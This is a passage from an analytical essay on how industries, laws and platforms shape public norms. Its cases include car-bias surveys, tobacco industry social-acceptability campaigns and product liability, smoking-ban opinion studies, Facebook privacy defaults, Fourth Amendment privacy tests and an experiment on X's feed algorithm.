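Driving gets people to work and brings food to shops, while smoking in a crowd benefits only the smoker, who could easily go elsewhere. Someone who accepts car fumes but not cigarette smoke may be weighing benefits against harms consistently. The largest gap in all three studies is therefore weak evidence of a double standard. The gap over stolen property can also be explained without one, since owners have to leave cars on the street but seldom need to leave a bag there.

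Comparing cars with dangerous machinery, or loud cars with loud music, is a better test because the things compared are about equally useful. Respondents still favoured cars, but by only 0.29 and 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. If there is a bias, it is probably much smaller than the contrast between 75 and 17 per cent suggests.

Defenders of the idea can reply that cars are so useful partly because people have rebuilt cities around them. A parent who drives her children to school because the road is too dangerous to cycle on is right that she needs the car. Her judgement is reasonable given her options, but it does not show that the options are good. The mother who eats last in Khader's example is in a similar position.

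The 2025 study was also meant to test where the bias comes from, but its design is a greater problem for this question. People who thought their friends and family favoured cars tended to show more of the bias, as did people in rural areas. But everyone answered only once, so the study cannot show that their surroundings caused the bias. People who like cars may choose friends who do too, or assume their friends agree. Some results also fit the theory badly. People's ratings of how well their local streets suited cars did not predict the bias, and those who saw their government as favouring cars over other ways of travelling showed less of it.

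The same survey suggests that public support for alternatives to cars may be easy to overlook. On average, respondents thought it slightly more important for people to be able to travel without a car than with one. Yet 66 per cent of the Americans believed they supported travel without cars more than their neighbours did, and 8 per cent believed they supported it less. People who think they are in a minority may keep quiet at public meetings, and officials may then mistake their silence for satisfaction with the existing roads. The samples were not nationally representative, so the percentages are rough.

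### Can car norms move back?

Stockholm's congestion charge provides better evidence on this question because surveys recorded attitudes before and after it began. Support doubled between just before the trial and 2011, and much of that increase took only months. Support rose even among the drivers who paid most often.

Stockholm and Cincinnati both asked residents to accept a limit on driving for the good of the city, but Stockholm held its referendum after a trial, while Cincinnati voted on a device that nobody had tried. The 1923 result shows what voters expected of governors, which may differ from what they would have thought after a year of using them, though they might have disliked governors even more by then. Stockholm's drivers also got clearer roads in return for the charge, whereas a governor would have slowed every journey on an open road.

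Accepting a charge is a smaller change than the one Norton describes. Most traffic continued to cross Stockholm's ring, and someone can support the charge while still believing that streets are for cars and that pedestrians should keep out of the way. Residents also did not return to an older, uninfluenced opinion. If they accepted the charge partly because it had become the status quo, as Eliasson suggests, Americans may have accepted crosswalks in the 1920s for the same reason.

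## Tobacco, social acceptance and product law

Lawsuits against tobacco companies have released more than 47 million pages of internal documents. Researchers can read what executives told one another about public opinion, so they have a fuller view of the industry's intentions than Norton had of motordom's.

### The campaign for social acceptance

In 1977 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies began to set up the International Committee on Smoking Issues. McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone (2008), in *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, reconstruct its work from about 1,000 documents. Its members agreed to maintain that there was still a "controversy" about whether smoking caused disease, and to resist warning labels that implied it did.

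One of the committee's groups, the Social Acceptability Working Party, studied what people thought of smoking. In its first report, the group described falling acceptance in several countries and warned that the industry would face "grave risks of further reverses" until people believed that smoke did not harm non-smokers. The group surveyed attitudes in 11 countries in 1978. It also started a project on the social costs and values of smoking, partly to "drive a wedge" between anti-smoking campaigners and other non-smokers.

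SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry sociological programs to influence public beliefs about smoking*, a summary of research by Anne Landman, Daniel Cortese and Stanton Glantz, describes how the project relied on sociologists, economists and philosophers whom the companies hired to produce arguments for smoking that did not concern health. These academics published their work without fully disclosing who had paid them, and the companies arranged favourable reviews of their books.

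Some of these efforts failed. The organisers of a 1981 conference at the University of Pennsylvania invited 10,000 people, and 22 came. The committee closed a group on smoking behaviour after one meeting, because research on the benefits of smoking might look in court like encouragement to smoke. A group on medical research called the plan to pursue only favourable results "unethical" and "downright stupid", and the committee closed that group too.

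The committee also hid results it disliked. It hired a British firm to analyse the industry's sales data, and the firm found that higher prices reduced smoking but found no significant relationship between advertising spending and smoking. When the firm refused to drop the finding about prices, the committee withheld that finding from the European Commission because it feared governments would raise taxes. The finding about advertising is weak evidence that advertising does not increase smoking, because it suited the committee, which was trying to prevent advertising bans.

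Internal documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted and paid for, but poor evidence of what the public came to believe. In 1979, for example, 59 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on tobacco and alcohol advertising. The committee had helped prepare the arguments against the ban, but the documents cannot show how many voters those arguments persuaded.

### Less offensive cigarettes

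The companies also tried to change cigarettes so that other people would mind them less. In *Tobacco industry consumer research on socially acceptable cigarettes*, Ling and Glantz identify 28 projects at four companies since the 1970s to develop cigarettes with less odour or less visible smoke. Smokers liked the idea. Many felt strong pressure not to smoke, which grew as they faced more restrictions.

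Almost all of these reduced-smoke cigarettes failed when smokers tried them or in test markets. Smokers said that only removing the smoke completely would satisfy non-smokers, and that they would not give up their own enjoyment for other people's comfort. Many preferred smoke-free places to a cigarette that produced less smoke. These failures suggest that a rich industry cannot create whatever norm it needs. Four large companies understood the norm that was hurting them and spent years researching it, but they could not persuade their own customers to buy cigarettes designed to get around it.

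### Courtesy as an alternative to law

Philip Morris had more success with restaurants and hotels. In 1989 it tested its Accommodation Program in Pittsburgh, which had just restricted smoking in public places. About 100 restaurants took part, and a red and green sign showed customers that smokers and non-smokers were both welcome. The test cost the company $2 million to $4 million. Philip Morris then took the idea abroad by launching Courtesy of Choice with the International Hotel Association. The programme recommended separate areas and better ventilation, and by late 2001 it was running in more than 50 countries.

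The company's stated objective, quoted in *The so-called "Spanish model"*, was to encourage self-regulation and "preserve the social acceptability of smoking". The company used the language of courtesy to present smoke as a question of manners between customers, leaving out disease and the waiters and bar staff who breathed the smoke all day. It was deliberately trying to change perception, which is one of Danaher and Sætra's mechanisms of moral change.

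The industry also concealed its role by acting through other organisations. When Beverly Hills banned smoking in restaurants in 1987, a new restaurant association, created by a public relations firm for the tobacco industry, announced that business had fallen by 30 per cent. The council weakened the ban, but sales tax records later showed that it had no effect on revenue. The restaurant association is a real counterpart to the secretly funded residents' association in the drone example.

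Sebrié and Glantz (2007), in *"Accommodating" smoke-free policies*, conclude that the most important result of the courtesy campaigns in several Latin American countries was to prevent meaningful smoke-free laws. However, a company can stop a law by persuading ministers or frightening restaurant owners, without changing public opinion. The industry seems to have been better at delaying laws than at reversing the decline in smoking's social acceptance that had alarmed it in the 1970s.

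### "Good tobacco"

In December 1957 Edwin Green sued the American Tobacco Company for injuries he blamed on Lucky Strike cigarettes. He died of lung cancer two months later. A jury decided that smoking had caused his death, but after two trials and three appeals the company escaped liability in 1969. Laposata, Barnes and Glantz, in *Tobacco Industry Influence on the American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts* (2012), attribute the outcome partly to a passage in a legal reference book.

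The American Law Institute, a private organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes Restatements that summarise the rules courts have developed. Restatements are not law, but judges often follow them. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, dealt with strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The section applied only to products that were "unreasonably dangerous".

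The Institute explained in a note, comment i, that a product is "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what people in the community generally know about it. Lawyers call this the consumer expectations test. Under comment i, good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk, but whiskey containing a poisonous amount of fusel oil is. "Good tobacco" is likewise not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. A smoker could therefore sue over a contaminated cigarette, but hardly over one made as the manufacturer intended.

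According to Laposata and colleagues, tobacco companies paid nothing in a product liability case until 1997, when they settled with non-smoking flight attendants for $300 million.

### How a company can shape its own liability

The consumer expectations test contains a feedback loop. Let *D* be the number of people a product injures out of every 100 who use it, and *E* the number that ordinary consumers expect it to injure. Roughly, the company is liable only if

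*D* > *E*.

Suppose the home heater whose fumes scar people's lungs injures 20 of every 100 owners. If owners expect about 2 injuries, the heater is far more dangerous than they think, and the company must pay. But if after many years everyone associates these heaters with a bad chest, and owners expect about 20 injuries, the company no longer has to pay, although the heater hurts as many people as before. The company could also have escaped liability by redesigning the heater to injure only 2 owners, but that would probably have cost more.

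Under this test, a company that hides the danger keeps *E* low, and the gap will count against it when the truth comes out. The company gains most if people have heard enough about the danger to count as informed, but also enough reassurance to keep buying. Tobacco companies came close to this position. They publicly insisted that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, while comment i treated the harmfulness of smoking as something consumers already understood.

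Courts have a good reason to consult consumers' expectations. People who buy a sharp knife know it can cut them, and if the maker had to pay for every cut, nobody would sell sharp knives. On this reasoning, the law leaves adults free to choose a risk they understand. This approach is close to the present-opinion view, since a court considers what people now expect but not who taught them to expect it.

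But people can expect a harm without accepting it. An owner who knows that the heater damages lungs may still think the company should pay for the damage or be barred from selling the heater. The test treats her knowledge as consent. It works even less well for an addictive product, because a smoker who learns about the danger at 30 may have started at 15. Privacy law has a similar problem, because it often protects only what people reasonably expect to keep private.

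### Did the industry influence the text?

Laposata and colleagues argue that the tobacco industry helped write its own exemption. They use internal documents to trace the drafts of section 402A and describe how the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, had its legal committee work on them. Industry lawyers met William Prosser, the scholar in charge of the Restatement, and the text changed afterwards to exempt "good tobacco". The American Law Institute removed the exemption when it replaced this part of the Restatement in 1997, but Laposata and colleagues think the new rules still made it almost impossible for smokers to win.

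The Institute's president, Roberta Ramo, and its director, Lance Liebman, replied that under its rules members must "leave our clients at the door", and that members make it a point of honour to say what they personally believe (quoted in the law blog Blackstone Today, 2013). Glantz (2013), who co-wrote the paper, complained in *American Law Institute tries to sidestep conflict of interest problems we documented* that Ramo and Liebman had ignored the documents and had suggested that his team did not understand how law works. The rule does not show how members behaved in the early 1960s, and it does not cover outside lawyers who approach the person writing the draft.

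The law professor Keith Hylton gave a more substantial reply in a review for Jotwell (2013). He accepts that tobacco lawyers lobbied Prosser and that outsiders can influence a Restatement much more easily than a court. But he calls the evidence that the lawyers changed Prosser's mind largely circumstantial. Many people lobby those who draft Restatements, and Prosser was known for describing the law carefully and accurately. Hylton thinks Prosser could have reached the same conclusion without any lobbying. By the mid-1960s the public had heard a great deal about the dangers of smoking, and warning labels appeared in 1966, so cigarettes may have been about as dangerous as consumers expected.

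That last argument fits later smokers better than it fits Green, who died eight years before the first labels. The drafts changed after the meeting, but the timing alone does not show why, and Prosser may have found the lawyers' arguments convincing because they were good. Still, the dispute over Prosser matters less than it seems. If Hylton is right, the industry did not need to influence the text, because a test based on expectations would have protected it once people expected cigarettes to be harmful.

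### The Izzarelli ruling

Courts have since moved away from the test. Hylton notes that most courts now weigh a product's risks against its usefulness in cases about its design. Under one common version, a design is defective if the company could have used a reasonable alternative that did less harm. *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame* suggests that lawyers consider whether e-cigarettes could count as such an alternative to ordinary cigarettes.

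In 2016 the Connecticut Supreme Court had to decide whether comment i still protected cigarette makers there. Barbara Izzarelli had started smoking at 12 and lost her larynx to cancer at 36. She argued that R.J. Reynolds had designed its Salem cigarettes to make people smoke more each day, regardless of the extra carcinogens they would inhale. She did not claim that the cigarettes were contaminated, so under comment i they were "good tobacco".

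The court ruled that comment i did not block her claim. It said the main test in Connecticut for a case like hers was whether a reasonable consumer, after weighing the product's risks and usefulness, would consider the design unreasonably dangerous. The court kept the older test for products that fail to meet even minimum safety expectations. Smokers' general knowledge that cigarettes are harmful therefore no longer decided the outcome.

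This weakens the feedback loop without removing it. A company cannot escape liability just by getting people used to the harm. But a jury that weighs a cigarette's usefulness has to give some value to the pleasure smokers get from it, and part of that pleasure may be relief from a craving the design created.

### Irish pubs after the smoking ban

A 1995 Philip Morris pamphlet listed Ireland among the countries where Courtesy of Choice was running or would soon run. On 29 March 2004 Ireland nevertheless became the first country to ban smoking in all workplaces, including pubs, without allowing separate smoking rooms.

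In *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (2006), Fong, Hyland and colleagues followed 769 Irish smokers from just before Ireland's smoking ban until eight or nine months after it. They interviewed 416 smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no ban yet, at the same times. The share of Irish smokers who had seen people smoking on their last visit to a pub fell from 98 to 5 per cent, while the UK share fell from 98 to 97 per cent.

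Opinion changed almost as quickly. Before the ban, 13 per cent of the Irish smokers said pubs should not allow smoking anywhere indoors, and afterwards 46 per cent did. The figure rose from 45 to 77 per cent for restaurants and from 43 to 67 per cent for workplaces. Support grew more in Ireland than in the UK for every type of venue, even after the researchers allowed for differences in age, income, how much people smoked and other factors.

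The comparison with the UK largely rules out a change in opinion shared by both countries, but the study was not a randomised experiment. About three in ten of the original participants dropped out, and they tended to be younger. Some remaining participants had quit smoking by the second interview, which may have made them more supportive of the ban. The funders included GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer, which sold products to help people quit, although Fong and colleagues state that funders had no role in the research.

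The wording of the question also made a large difference. When interviewers asked directly whether people supported a total ban in pubs, 64 per cent of Irish smokers said yes, compared with 25 per cent of British smokers. When the question instead listed options that included allowing smoking in some indoor areas, 46 per cent of Irish smokers chose a total ban for pubs. Yet 83 per cent called the new law a good thing overall, so some smokers apparently approved of it while still preferring that pubs allow some indoor smoking.

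Some of the change may reflect learning. Almost all the Irish smokers noticed that pubs were less smoky, and 94 per cent said their local pubs enforced the law completely, so they knew the ban could work. But Fong and colleagues also point to the common finding that people adjust their attitudes to match their behaviour, and they credit a campaign before the ban with answering opponents. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Not everyone accepted the ban, and 35 per cent of those still smoking said they avoided pubs because of it.

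### Scotland, France and the limits of the pattern

Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in March 2006. In *The impact of smokefree legislation in Scotland*, Hyland, Hassan and colleagues (2009) repeated the Irish design with the rest of the UK as the comparison, and found that support for smoke-free policies rose more in Scotland over the year after the ban. The rest of the UK was about to get its own bans, so opinion there may also have started to shift, which would make the effect in Scotland look smaller than it was.

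Brown, Moodie and Hastings (2009), in *A longitudinal study of policy effect (smoke-free legislation) on smoking norms*, studied perceived norms among 507 smokers from Scotland and 507 from the rest of the UK. After the ban, the Scottish smokers felt somewhat more strongly that society disapproved of smoking. In both groups, smokers who felt this disapproval more strongly were more likely to intend to quit.

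The change in opinion can last for years. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports that support for smoke-free workplaces among French smokers rose from 41.5 per cent before the law to 54.3 per cent at the first survey after it and 68.5 per cent at the next. Among non-smokers, of whom the law required nothing new, support rose from 52.9 to 62.1 and then 73.4 per cent. Since the ban stayed in force throughout, these figures cannot show whether support would last if the ban were repealed.

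Other countries fit the pattern less well. According to *Correlates of the support for smoke-free policies among smokers*, earlier surveys found varied support for these policies in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* suggests that norms among daily smokers in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia may depend less on smoking policy than researchers had supposed. One possible reason is that people who come to dislike smoking often quit, so surveys of daily smokers no longer include them.

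### What separates the law from the campaign?

The Irish government produced some of the approval that it could later cite to defend the law. Philip Morris had hoped to produce approval too, so a critic of the industry needs to explain why this was acceptable for the government but not for the company.

One difference between the government's efforts and the tobacco industry's was how open they were. In 2004 the Scottish Executive announced that it wanted people to reject smoking as "an outdated and unfashionable practice", according to *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers before and after the implementation of smoke-free legislation in Scotland*. Anyone who disliked that aim could argue against it or vote against the government. But when Philip Morris helped pay for a position paper by HOTREC, the European hotel and restaurant lobby, HOTREC asked the company to keep its name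 off the document.

The claims for and against smoking bans also differed in accuracy. Breathing other people's smoke causes disease, and the Scottish study cites an estimate that exposure at work killed more than 600 UK workers a year. The industry told restaurant owners that bans would ruin them, but even a Philip Morris lobbyist reported that this was untrue.

In one respect the law is harder to defend than the courtesy signs, because restaurants could ignore the signs but Irish publicans had to obey the ban. The usual defence is that smoke harms people who have not agreed to breathe it, which Bowles used as an example of one person's preferences harming others. That defence would not justify a law that changed smokers' opinions only for their own good.

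Supporters of the present-opinion view do not have to explain the difference between the government and the industry. Passing the ban also did not require smokers' consent, because non-smokers in Ireland outnumbered smokers by more than three to one. If smokers were a quarter of the public and 13 per cent of them supported a total ban in pubs, a majority required about 62 per cent of non-smokers. Once smokers' support rose to 46 per cent, about 51 per cent of non-smokers was enough. A ban that had a bare majority when it passed would have become much harder to repeal simply because it was in force.

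Anyone who would discount an opinion because Philip Morris shaped it should also hesitate to use the rise in Irish smokers' support from 13 to 46 per cent as proof that the ban was right, since a government has an interest in the popularity of its own laws. A regulator who discounted only opinions shaped by concealment could count the smokers' new view, because the government acted openly. But the ban can be justified without their approval, since the near disappearance of smoke from pubs would have protected bar staff even if every smoker had gone on hating the law.

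On the formation view, the openness and accuracy of the Irish and Scottish campaigns count strongly in their favour, but people may not have been able to reject the result. Stockholm ended its congestion charge trial before asking residents whether they wanted the charge back. Ireland could have written an expiry date into its smoking ban and then held a vote. By then, though, months in cleaner pubs might have changed smokers' views, and bar workers would have had to breathe smoke again if voters had rejected the ban.

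## Social media, privacy expectations and political attitudes

In January 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, told an interviewer at a technology awards ceremony that people had become comfortable sharing more information, "more openly and with more people". He said Facebook was updating its system to reflect this change in norms, which would favour the company.

Facebook changed its privacy settings a month before Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about privacy and social norms. According to ACLU of Northern California's *Is Privacy on Facebook So Last Decade?*, the new defaults exposed far more of each profile to the whole internet, and users could no longer hide their lists of friends. Prince (2010), in *Facebook CEO*, reported Zuckerberg's remarks under a headline saying that privacy was not the social norm. A transcript in *Things Mark Zuckerberg Has Not Said* (2010), a post on the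 law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, shows that he did not go that far, but he did say of the new settings that "we decided that these would be the social norms now". According to the post, he also conflated changes that began outside Facebook with changes that Facebook had helped to cause.

### What strangers could see

*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) provides data that could be used to test Zuckerberg's claim. It followed 5,076 people, mostly undergraduates, who belonged to Facebook's Carnegie Mellon University network in 2005. Each year up to 2011, the researchers viewed the profiles from an account with no friends and noted what a stranger in the same network could see.

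| Visible to strangers (% of users) | Nov 2005 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 86 | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| Political views | 60 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| High school | 86 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Home town | 79 | 14 | 33 | 41 |
| Favourite music | 67 | 14 | 37 | 36 |

Between 2005 and 2009, before Zuckerberg spoke, these users became less open with strangers about all 12 of the tracked items.

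Then seven of the items, including the last three in the table, became more visible. Stutzman and colleagues trace this to Facebook's new privacy settings of December 2009 and to a change in April 2010, when Facebook began turning items such as home towns and favourite bands into links to public pages. Users saw a prompt with buttons for "Link All" and "Ask Me Later", and an option in smaller type to choose pages one by one, but no button for refusing. The seven items match the ones Facebook converted. Dates of birth and political views, which it did not convert, continued to disappear from public view. If users had simply come to care less about privacy, those items would probably have reappeared too.

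Zuckerberg was probably right that people were sharing more overall. Facebook kept adding things to share, such as status updates and tagged photographs, and it said in 2011 that the average user's sharing was doubling every year. Most of this seems to have been meant for friends, although Facebook, outside apps and, indirectly, advertisers could use it too. The panel contradicts only his claim about openness, and only for early users at one university. Surveys and a study of users in New York also found people hiding more from strangers.

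### Did the users' values change?

The fall in public sharing and its later rise do not show what these users valued. In 2005 a student's profile was visible mainly to other students and staff. In 2006 Facebook began admitting people from outside universities and schools, and the Carnegie Mellon network grew from about 6,000 profiles to 22,000. Someone who had always wanted to keep her date of birth from employers and distant relatives had more reason to hide it in 2009, even though her values had not changed. She may also have become better at using the privacy settings, which had become more detailed.

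The rise is even weaker evidence. In a 2011 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Facebook had not adequately told users that its privacy tool would override some of their earlier choices. A user who clicked through the tool could have made her friend list public without knowing it. Bowles's test for a changed preference is whether it carries over to other settings, but the panel has no records of what users did elsewhere.

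If Facebook had cited the extra home towns on display in 2010 as proof that people no longer minded showing them, it would have been citing an effect of its own settings. Engineers who set speed limits by the 85th percentile rule similarly rely on speeds that the road itself encourages. Drivers at least choose their speed, while some Facebook users may not have known that anything had changed.

Most of the seven items were still more visible in May 2011 than before the changes. Facebook's new arrangements were still in place, so this does not show that the increase would have lasted without them. To test that, the company would have had to restore the old settings and see what users did.

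### Laws that depend on what people expect

Some laws give people only as much privacy as they reasonably expect, so a change in expectations can change their rights. The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for a search. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court had to decide whether agents had searched a man by recording his calls from a public telephone booth. Justice John Marshall Harlan proposed a test that courts still use. Under this test, as restated in *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025), the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

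Judges and scholars soon noticed that this test could be circular, because courts protect the privacy people expect, and those expectations depend on what courts protect. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that police could enter any home without a warrant. Nobody would then expect privacy at home, so on a literal reading of the test, nobody would have a right to it. The Court said that judges should in such a case disregard the expectations the government had produced and ask what people ought to be able to expect. This is a form of discounting, although the Court reserved it for extreme cases.

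Technology can start the same circle without any announcement, as Justice Samuel Alito warned in 2012. The Court had already made one rule depend on how widely a technology is used. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house to look for the lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court held that this was a search because the device was "not in general public use" and revealed details of the home that agents could once have learned only by going inside. It did not say how common a device must be to meet that test. If heat cameras became a standard feature of phones, the police could argue that they no longer needed a warrant to use one. People could then lose some protection even if they had never bought such a phone and their views about privacy had not changed.

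Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses expectations in a narrower way. A company may sometimes process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. According to the regulation's preamble, this weighing should consider what people can reasonably expect at the time and in the context of collection, given their relationship with the company. This offers some protection, because a company that collected data in 2015 should not be able to justify a new use by what its customers expect in 2025. But newer customers may already expect less privacy when their data is collected, so the rule would protect them less.

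Under all these rules, as under the consumer expectations test in product law, a company or government can benefit from lowering what people expect. How serious this weakness is depends on how easily expectations change.

### A ruling that most people missed

Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether a court ruling can change people's expectations of privacy. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Lower courts had often allowed such searches, and the ruling led the evening news on two national networks. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed separate samples of between 700 and 1,399 Americans two weeks before the ruling, a week after it, and one and two years later.

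Before the ruling, survey respondents thought on average that 66 per cent of the listed phone searches, such as reading an arrested person's text messages, required a warrant. The figure was 72 per cent a week after the ruling, but it was back to 66 after a year and was 65 after two. Expectations of privacy, on a five-point scale, rose from 2.79 to 3.00 and then fell to 2.74 and 2.78. The increase came entirely from the 40 per cent who said they had heard of the ruling. Answers about physical searches, such as opening a backpack, did not change significantly.

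The two law professors want judges to consult surveys, and they conclude that the responses would not merely reflect the judges' own rulings. The evidence for this is good for rulings like *Riley*. But *Riley* gave people more privacy, and the public already thought that most of these searches required a warrant, so many people had little to change their minds about. A ruling that took away a right people believed they had might affect them differently. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) did not settle this question, because the Court again ruled in favor of privacy, this time for phone location records.

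The study also concerns a court ruling rather than a technology. Most people never see the police search a phone, and can forget a news story within months, whereas people who use a social media app see every day what sharing is normal on it. In the surveys, expectations about technology seemed to be shifting for other reasons too. Over the two years, people became less sure that police would violate reasonable expectations by remotely switching on a suspect's webcam (the average fell from 4.03 to 3.75) or that facial recognition at a stadium would do so (2.67 to 2.47). Kugler and Strahilevitz do not attribute these declines to *Riley* because they went in the opposite direction from the ruling and did not begin in the week after it. Growing familiarity with cameras may explain them, but nobody tested this.

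Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that privacy expectations might shift over decades, and say it would be to the public's credit if its expectations adjusted to changing realities. This reasonably answers the concern that surveys would be out of date before a trial ended, but not the concern about cars, where the dispute was over the slow change in what Americans expected of a street.

### What other people think

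In *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (*Florida Law Review*, 2025), Jacobi and Jaeger also found little sign that legal precedent or government action changes privacy expectations, but data about other people's opinions had a strong effect.

Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) asked 118 American adults to rate the intrusiveness of various police methods from 0 to 100, according to slides they presented before publication. They compared the answers with a 1993 study that had used 15 of the same methods. The two sets of ratings were closely related, even though courts had allowed many of the practices in the 30 years between them. Officers looking through someone's bank records scored 72 in 1993 and 86 in the new survey. The exception was police questioning a person on a public pavement for ten minutes, which fell from 70 to 46. People may have got used to such questioning through court rulings, police practice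 or the heavy news coverage of street stops, but the survey does not show which.

In the second study, the same people read about police obtaining information stored by new technologies. Before rating each case, they read that 23, 51, 74 or 89 per cent of society thought people had a reasonable expectation of privacy there. They gave higher ratings after seeing any of the three majorities than after seeing the minority, but their ratings did not detectably differ between 51 and 89 per cent, so they seem to have responded to what most people thought regardless of the size of the majority.

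If that is right, a published survey can change the opinion it measures, and a small error could matter a great deal. Suppose 49 per cent of the public expects privacy in the recordings of a smart doorbell, and two polling firms report 48 and 51 per cent. Both results are within the normal margin of error. But people who read the second poll, which shows a majority, may come to expect more privacy than people who read the first, and the next survey will then partly measure the effect of the last one. A chief executive can supply the same kind of information without a survey by telling the public that everyone has become comfortable with sharing.

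The effect may not last, though. Kugler and Strahilevitz also told people about *Riley* at the end of their questionnaire and then repeated the questions. Among those who had not known of the ruling, expectations of privacy rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the rise that the ruling had produced in the public a week after the news. People who have just read a fact in a survey may assume that the researchers want them to use it. Jacobi and Jaeger's participants answered straight after seeing the figures, so their study shows that opinion about privacy can change but does not show whether the change lasts.

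### Seven weeks on X

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) comes closer to measuring a technology's effect on its users. In 2023, X let people choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, left some out and added others from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users without X's help and asked which feed they already used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

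This amounts to two experiments. Some of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and some of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched it off. For each group, the table compares those who switched with those who did not.

| Difference in percentage points | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
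| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain every difference in the last column, but is unlikely to explain those in the column before it. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. About 15 per cent of participants said they had not mostly kept to their assigned feed, so the effect on those who did may have been slightly larger.

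Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people identified with, or in how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. Someone's party is often part of their identity, and seven weeks is a short time to change that, while opinions about a current investigation are easier to change. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely changing, though the sample was too small to be sure.

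An effect of this size could change the majority view only on a closely divided question. Suppose 52 per cent of people who have never used the algorithmic feed support a policy, and using the feed lowers support by 5.5 points. The majority disappears once about 36 per cent of the public uses the feed. If support had started at 56 per cent, the policy would keep its majority even if everyone used it. The experiment shows that a platform can change what its users want from politics, but it did not ask how the government should regulate X, so any effect on those views is a guess.

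### Why switching off did not undo it

Participants also let the researchers record posts from both of their feeds, and these posts help to explain the asymmetry. Political activists' share of posts rose from 21 per cent in the chronological feed to 27 per cent in the algorithmic one, while news outlets' share fell from 27 to 11 per cent. The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

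People who switched the algorithm on saw posts from conservative activists they had not been following, and some began to follow them. Those accounts keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off, because the chronological feed shows whatever the user follows. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on. That is roughly 24 posts in every 100 instead of 15. People who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts they had followed while using it, and their opinions did not change.

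This mechanism helps explain an earlier result that many people had taken as evidence that the algorithms were not to blame. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. These users had already been using the algorithmic feeds, so the experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. The two studies agree on that effect, but the Meta study could not show how the algorithm had affected people when they first encountered it.

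Studies in which people left Facebook altogether fit this explanation fairly well, since leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. As Gauthier and colleagues report, one study in 2018 found that political polarisation fell. Another, during the 2020 election, found a drop in support for Trump, but it missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

The explanation has a gap, however, because nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two columns of the table describe different people, who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently, in ways the surveys did not capture. X is also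 more political than Facebook or Instagram, and its owner may have different aims for its algorithm. In another experiment, researchers reranked hostile political posts within X's algorithmic feed, which changed how people felt about the other party. So people who are used to an algorithm can still be influenced by a change in what it shows them.

If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the change in opinion lasts because people still follow the accounts that helped cause it. Those accounts work like the "moral niche" that Hopster and colleagues think preserved the plough's gender norms. *Riley* left no comparable reminder, and its effect was gone within a year. A regulator could not learn what X's users would have thought without the algorithm by ordering the company to switch it off and then polling them. The regulator would need people who had not yet used the algorithm,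 or a record of users' opinions from before they used it.

### Users who would rather nobody used it

People may use a platform heavily without approving of it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied this among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked how much money each student would want for giving up the app for a while, first if everyone else kept using it and then if most other students at the university gave it up too. Students wanted a substantial payment to leave while everyone else stayed, but many would have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. The economists call this a collective trap.

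A student can sincerely want to keep an app and also wish that nobody had it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each student would be $50 worse off as the only person without the app, because she would miss the jokes and the invitations, but $20 better off if nobody had it. Each student would keep the app to avoid the $50 loss. An economist who looked only at that figure would conclude that the app was worth $50 to each of them, but they would all vote to abolish it.

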